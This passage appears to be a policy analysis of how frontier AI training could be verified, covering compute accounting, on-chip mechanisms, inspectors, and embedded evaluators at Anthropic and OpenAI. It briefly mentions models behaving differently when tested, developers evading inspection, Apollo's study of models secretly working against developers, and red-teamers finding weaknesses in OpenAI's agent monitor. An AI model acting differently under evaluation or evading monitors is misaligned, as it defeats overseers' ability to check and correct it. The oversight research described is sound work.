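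Power meters and similar sensors make up the third layer. Inspectors would repeat selected parts of the declared training on computers they trust, then check whether all the declared jobs add up to the amount of computing implied by the meter readings. This too could work with existing chips, but it requires access to the data centre and to samples of the developer's code and data, and the developer might design those samples to fool the test.

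The adding-up is also inexact. Suppose a developer declares a run of 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP that took 10 million chip-days at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed. If the chips actually ran at 45 per cent, the job took only 8.9 million chip-days, leaving 1.1 million, enough to train an undeclared model with about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently a job could have run, but Baker and colleagues say this can't yet be calculated well enough.

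### Employees and spies

The remaining three layers rely on people and need much less preparation. Whistleblower programmes, the fourth layer, could expose hidden data centres as well as false test results. Staff would need a confidential channel and protection from their own government, which a cheating government is unlikely to provide.

Interviews would require a right to question employees. Inspectors could look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts, but the employees might be as well rehearsed as those at Biopreparat. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

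National intelligence agencies, the sixth layer, need nobody's permission and can search for undeclared sites, but other countries can't easily check what they report. If the United States accused China of a secret training run and refused to reveal its source, Brazil or Indonesia would have to decide which country to believe.

### How long the hardware would take

Estimates of readiness differ widely. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the chip and sensor layers until research progresses substantially. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. He puts on-chip metering in the third category, "requires R&D", and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four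 years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and early 2035.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by a panel of independent scientists, reports a much wider range. Its most optimistic experts thought hardware useful for verification between states could reach production at scale in two years with tens of millions of dollars. The most pessimistic thought such hardware was impossible.

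The optimists are closer to Ansari than they seem, because their two-year estimate only runs until factories start mass-producing the chips. Adding his four years for the chips to spread gives six, which is within his range. The pessimists instead question whether any chip can withstand a government that keeps it in its own building and has unlimited time to attack it. Ansari replies that the hardware only needs to show that someone has tampered with it, like a seal on a container.

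The brief is also more hopeful about simpler checks, saying that outsiders can verify the amount, use and location of computing power now or in the near future. Ansari agrees that cloud companies' records are usable today, and reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when users cooperated. Even at that accuracy, a keeper who screened 10,000 jobs would misjudge about 500. No one has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Both assessments can be right, because the brief mostly describes companies willing to be checked, while Ansari considers what would happen if they weren't.

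According to the brief, one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so if a few firms agreed, they could add new features to nearly all of them. Ansari thinks this concentration may not last much longer than the research takes, which gives the work some urgency.

### Three claims and who could check them

The value of inspection depends on what a developer is claiming. The table compares three claims that a registry might receive.

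| Claim | Registry without verification | Outside monitoring | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We trained no model above the threshold" | Records a signed denial, and perhaps a mismatch in chip-hours | Can confirm it only if the developer has too few chips | Could confirm it for known sites if inspectors account for nearly all chip time |
| "This model passed these tests" | Records the developer's scores | Can repeat the tests on a released version | Can test the model itself, even before release |
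| "This run has stopped" | Records a date | Can see that a site is idle, but not what a busy site is doing | Can establish what declared chips are doing, but a copy may be running elsewhere |

The claim about the threshold is the hardest to verify because it covers everything the developer did. A site with 100,000 chips of the kind assumed for Abilene provides 10 million chip-days in 100 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 580,000 of them, or 6 per cent. Inspectors who could account for 90 per cent of the site's work still couldn't rule out a model above the threshold. They would also have to be sure that the developer had no other site. Raising the threshold would make the claim easier to verify but less useful.

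Test results are much easier to verify. Confidential computing would let the developer supply a model and the inspector supply secret test questions, with each side learning only the score. The UN board says that recent chips can already do some of this, though probably not securely against every government. Baker and colleagues point out that when outsiders test a released model without the developer's help, a dishonest company might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them special answers.

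Inspection can establish whether a developer reported its test results honestly, though inspectors would still have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses. Even an honestly reported good score doesn't show that a model is safe, because the tests may be poor or the model may behave differently when it is being tested.

Satellites could detect almost no sign that a training run had halted, because the owner of a billion-dollar data centre will use the chips for other work and the cooling fans will keep running. An on-site inspector could confirm that the run had stopped on the day of the visit, but only taps or sensors that work continuously could show that it stayed stopped. The developer could also copy the half-trained model to another site. Baker and colleagues suggest a second check, since continuing the work would eventually produce a stronger model with a suspicious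 training history. That might expose the cheating months later, which is too late if the aim was to prevent a dangerous model from existing.

### The case for an AI inspectorate

Haydn Belfield's proposal for an international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, is part of a larger plan. As Ansari summarises it, countries would regulate AI at home according to computing power and join a secure chips agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the United States would lead an allied partnership to develop frontier AI. The agency would need the other parts, because inspectors are of little use without national rules to check compliance against and a way to keep chips from countries that refuse inspection.

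The argument for inspectors is strongest when governments want to limit AI as well as describe it. A state that slows down while its rival secretly carries on may lose a great deal, so it will want better evidence than a form its rival filled in. Baker and colleagues add a commercial argument. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, partly because it can't tell what buyers do with them. If buyers could prove they weren't using the chips for military work, American companies could sell more, and the buyers would have a reason to accept checks.

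Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle in AI than in nuclear power because a model is much easier to steal than a reactor. Someone with access to a model's weights could copy years of work in a few hours. The UN board warns that even a data centre's location or size can reveal strategic information. Among other things, it suggests that rival states jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive work. That could protect a model during a test, but it does little to show what a state is doing in its own buildings.

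A chip that enforces an agreement would also give somebody power over its owner. Some of the proposals that Ansari reviews would make chips stop when they reach a limit, or run only with a valid licence. China would be very unlikely to install chips that Washington could switch off, and American companies would be just as reluctant to install chips that a UN office could switch off. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such action. They recognise that verification could concentrate information and power even if it worked as planned.

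Verification is of no use if the leading states refuse it, as they do now. Baker and colleagues reply that fear can change minds quickly, and cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is plausible, but a crisis wouldn't shorten the research by much. Governments that suddenly wanted verification in 2028 would have whistleblowers, interviews and spies, but they would have the hardware only if someone had already funded its development. Funding it now commits nobody to a treaty, and is cheap by the industry's standards if the optimists' estimate of tens of millions of dollars is roughly right.

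### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can also admit outside evaluators without waiting for a treaty. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give its own evaluators "employee-like access". Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, where officials work inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and the biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its supervisors and can't ask them to leave.

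According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication of the findings because they feared the reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic had softened its position by 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work there. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what was redacted.

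This goes well beyond METR's earlier work for Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered part of Anthropic's February risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators who depend on such material see mainly what the company thinks to give them, while someone working inside the company may hear about things they didn't know to ask for.

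Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Faculty, an Accenture subsidiary and Anthropic's first evaluator, is the least independent on paper. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

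OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists their tasks beside those of two of Anthropic's evaluators.

| Evaluator | Host | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
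| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | One run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public findings on internal models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

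Depending on the task, OpenAI gives the assessors access to resources including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company's previous outside investigators, who studied the Hugging Face attack, had six days on site. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics share its main complaint that OpenAI decides too much of what the assessors see.

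Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

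Some staff may still hesitate to tell assessors about problems. In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other researchers more reluctant to speak up.

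In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the programme but fairly argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise, partly because no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Still, short visits can be productive. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. The new programme's results will take longer, as Apollo's four months run until at least mid-March 2027.

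A registry could be more accurate if it had embedded evaluators countersign its entries. At Anthropic, METR's team might be able to compare a declared compute figure with the company's chip logs. The team couldn't easily use the formula based on parameters, because the model's architecture is off limits unless Anthropic makes an exception. OpenAI's assessors could comment on the runs and tests they studied, but none has the job of finding what the company left out. Both arrangements also fall short of inspection because they depend on the company's consent, which it could withdraw just when there was something to find.

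### Why inspectors would need the registry

Verification plans begin with declarations because inspectors need a statement to check. Baker and colleagues assume that a developer or state first reports its models and computers, and that inspectors then look for errors and omissions. Without the report, an inspector who finds 10,000 chips in a warehouse can't tell whether anyone has broken a rule. The UN board likewise expects a gradual approach to start with self-reporting, or with records that cryptography makes hard to falsify, because the hardware isn't ready.

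It also describes a way to partly enforce early declarations. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a very capable model, and cloud companies would check for the notice before renting out the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. A developer with its own data centre could still train without giving notice, and one without could try to rent chips in a country outside the scheme.

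An inventory of chips is the most valuable information a registry could collect now for later inspectors. Each owner would declare how many chips it has, of what type and where, and then report purchases, sales and scrapped chips. If the count starts only when inspectors arrive, they will have no way of knowing which chips had already disappeared. Epoch AI estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Losing track of 1 per cent would leave 150,000 unaccounted for, enough for about five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

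Inspectors would also need evidence about models that developers had already trained. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and someone with the right data can start from one copy, repeat a short stretch of training and check whether it produces the next copy. But developers may delete the copies, data and logs once the model is finished. A registry should require them to keep these for a fixed number of years and to declare what they have kept, without asking them to hand any of it over.

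The registry could stop a developer from rewriting its records later by storing a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the file's contents, so a company can submit it without giving away secrets. The same method would let an inspector in 2033 confirm that a model in use is the one that passed a test in 2027.

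A fingerprint can't show that the records were true when they were registered. A developer could invent its logs in 2027 and register those. But it would have to invent them before knowing which stretch of training an inspector would later choose to repeat, and it couldn't change them afterward without the fingerprint no longer matching.
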